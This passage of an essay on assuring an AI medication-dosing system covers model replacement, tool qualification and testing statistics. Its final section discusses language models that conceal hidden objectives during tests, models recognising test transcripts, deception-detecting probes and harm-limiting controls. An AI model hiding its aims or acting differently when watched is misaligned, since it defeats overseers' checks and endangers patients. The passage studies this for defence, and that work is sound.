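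### Replacing the model with a better one

Four months later, the supplier offers a new model with much higher scores on medical exams. Overdoses are still just as deadly, and the hospital wants the same limit and confidence, so it still requires 3,688 clean cases. The better model is more likely to meet that requirement.

| Evidence | After the change of model |
|---|---|
| Severity grade | Stands, because the role and access are the same |
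| Proof about the dose-limit program | Stands, if the new model's output has the same format |
| Approved dose table | Stands until its own review date |
| Results of the 3,688 cases | Lapse |
| The cases themselves, with the reviewers' judgements | Reusable as test material |
| Pharmacists' results on planted errors | Need repeating, since the new model may make subtler mistakes |
| The developer's tests of safeguards against misuse | Lapse, and the developer must supply new ones |

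The 29 checked meeting drafts would lapse too if the note-taker changed, but replacing them takes only three weeks.

Aviation has a precedent in DO-330, a companion to DO-178C for the tools that engineers use to build and check software. A tool that checks code can replace a human reviewer, so a fault in the tool may let an error reach the aircraft. Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215* that the rigour required depends on what a tool error could do and on the level of the aircraft software. Engineers can qualify a tool only for a particular user's context, however well it has worked elsewhere.

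Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, summarises the rules for reusing a qualified tool. If the tool, its environment and its required functions are unchanged, the qualification stands. If only the environment has changed, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, it needs requalification, and an impact analysis determines how much of the old evidence is still valid. Bhagat and Jingar (2013), in *Impact of DO-178C on Software Tool Qualification*, study this kind of reuse for a company's automated test equipment. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-330 and sets out a similar analysis for changes to previously approved aircraft software.

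In these terms, moving the dosing system to a sister hospital changes its surroundings, so the sister hospital would have to show that its patients, records and units of measurement are equivalent. Replacing the language model changes the tool. The comparison is imperfect because an engineer can often trace which functions a change to ordinary code affects, but nobody can do that for a new language model. All the evidence about its behaviour therefore has to lapse.

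Under R-BED's defaults, evidence that depends critically on the model needs a review after a patch, a new test after a minor update, and complete replacement after a major one. Srivastava acknowledges that the rules do not cover a series of small patches that add up to a large change. The hospital should set its own limit on such patches, and its contract should stop the supplier from changing the model without notice.

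Reusing stored cases partly answers the reasonable criticism that such a scheme is too slow for a field where new models arrive every few months. If the new model recommends exactly the same dose as before in 95% of the stored cases, reviewers need to grade only the other 184, which takes each reviewer about 15 hours. The hospital might take half its cases from this store and collect the rest afresh, which would cut collection time from ten weeks to about five. The stored cases must stay hidden from the supplier, or the new model may succeed because it was developed using them. Zietsman also points to American rules for medical devices under which manufacturers define in advance which changes they may make and what results would trigger a new submission.

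A bigger temptation is to drop the pharmacist because the model is better. The system alone would then have to meet the limit of 1 in 10,000. Showing that at 95% confidence would take 29,956 cases without a failure, or about 18 months of patients.

### The cost of waiting

The most serious objection to the scheme is that, if the new model is better, some patients will suffer while the hospital tests it. A rough estimate is possible for a hospital that has no dosing system yet. During the full test of 3,688 patients, its present methods would produce about 0.74 dangerous doses. A system that let through a dangerous dose for only 1 in 100,000 patients would produce about 0.04, so waiting would lead to about 0.7 more dangerous doses. But a bad system that let one through for 1 in 1,000 patients would produce 3.7, about three more than present methods.

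On these figures, using the system immediately is better only if the chance that it is bad is below about 19%. That threshold is, if anything, too high, because the calculation covers only the test period, and without a test a bad system might stay in use for much longer. The hospital cannot tell from an exam score whether the chance is above or below the threshold.

The fair comparison is also narrower than it looks. Tan considers a process in which AI handles the cases that a check accepts and people handle the rest as well as before. The improvement in the share of correct results is then at least

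P(accepted) × (*q* − η − γ)

where *q* is the staff's error rate on the accepted cases, η is the rate at which accepted AI outputs break the approved rule, and γ is the rate at which they follow the rule but are still wrong. Suppose a system handles 80% of patients, staff err on 2 in 10,000 of these, and η and γ add up to 1 in 10,000. The gain is at least 0.8 in 10,000. If staff err on 5 in 10,000 patients overall, because they also treat the hardest cases, a supplier who used that figure would claim a gain four times as large.

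Where present care is poor, the hospital can often find a safe partial use for the system. On a night shift without a pharmacist, it could warn a doctor about a suspicious dose without proposing one. Merely limiting the system to 5% of patients would be a weaker precaution. Srivastava points out that a small share limits how many people a fault can reach but doesn't protect those it does reach, and therefore requires a working safeguard against the harm.

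### What correct doses cannot show

Suppose someone asks the hospital to certify that the model has no hidden objectives, such as an aim it conceals during tests and pursues later. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no amount of behavioural testing can support this claim. They accept such tests as evidence of bias, robustness or the presence of a capability. But a model that hides an objective well enough leaves the same test record as a model that has none.

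Bayes' rule shows the problem. Let *h* be the probability, before testing, that the model has a hidden objective, and let *s* be the probability that such a model would pass every test. If an honest model always passes, then after a pass

P(hidden objective | pass) = *hs* / (*hs* + 1 − *h*)

If *s* is 1, the answer is *h*. A 1% suspicion is still 1% after 3,688 good doses, or after a million. If the model had an even chance of being exposed, the suspicion would fall to about 0.5%, but nobody knows the right value of *s*. Models can partly recognise tests. Konrad and colleagues cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling test transcripts from real ones and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

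Silent running helps a little, because the model receives the same live records as in real use and is less likely to detect a difference. But silent running would not reveal an objective triggered by a rare drug or by a date next year. The claim therefore remains unresolved, and the hospital has three options.

| Option | What the hospital could then claim | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower use | Harm stays within set limits whatever the model's aims | The limits need evidence of their own, and the system does less |
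| Other evidence | Internal tests found no sign of deception | The methods are immature and need access to the model's internals |
| Refusal | Nothing | Patients lose any benefit |

Narrower use is the best choice for the dosing system. It cannot place orders, a separate program caps every dose, and a pharmacist sees each recommendation. The hospital can test those limits directly by having someone choose doses meant to get past them. Seth and Sankarapu rightly note that controls like these don't show whether the model is honest, but it is usually more useful for a hospital to know how much harm a dishonest model could do. If the model deliberately chose harmful doses below the cap, they would get through only if the pharmacist missed them, so the planted errors should include some designed to look plausible.

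The most promising other evidence comes from linear probes, which are simple statistical tests for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. At that rate, 20,000 recommendations a year would produce about 200 false alarms. If 1 response in 10,000 were deceptive, the probes would also catch about two real cases. A monitor could manage the resulting four alarms a week, but the absence of an alarm would not prove that the model is honest.

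Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot to test whether outsiders can reproduce such results. A verifier would repeat the developer's probe, disable the internal components said to be responsible for a behaviour, and compare the model before and after safety training. The verifier would work on secure hardware that keeps the weights secret. The full set of tests is not yet practical for the largest models. If the pilot fails, Seth and Sankarapu propose that governments ask developers to prove narrower claims.

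Konrad and colleagues agree that looking inside a model is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, but they would not base a deployment decision on that alone. They cite a clinical study that found a 53-point gap between how well a model's internal activity registered a hazard and how well its answers, which a hospital would rely on, reflected it.

The hospital should refuse a use when it can neither limit the harm nor obtain the evidence. A system that set doses overnight on every ward, with no cap and no pharmacist, would depend entirely on the model's good behaviour. The hospital should refuse that use however well the model scores, though it can still use the same model to draft meeting notes.
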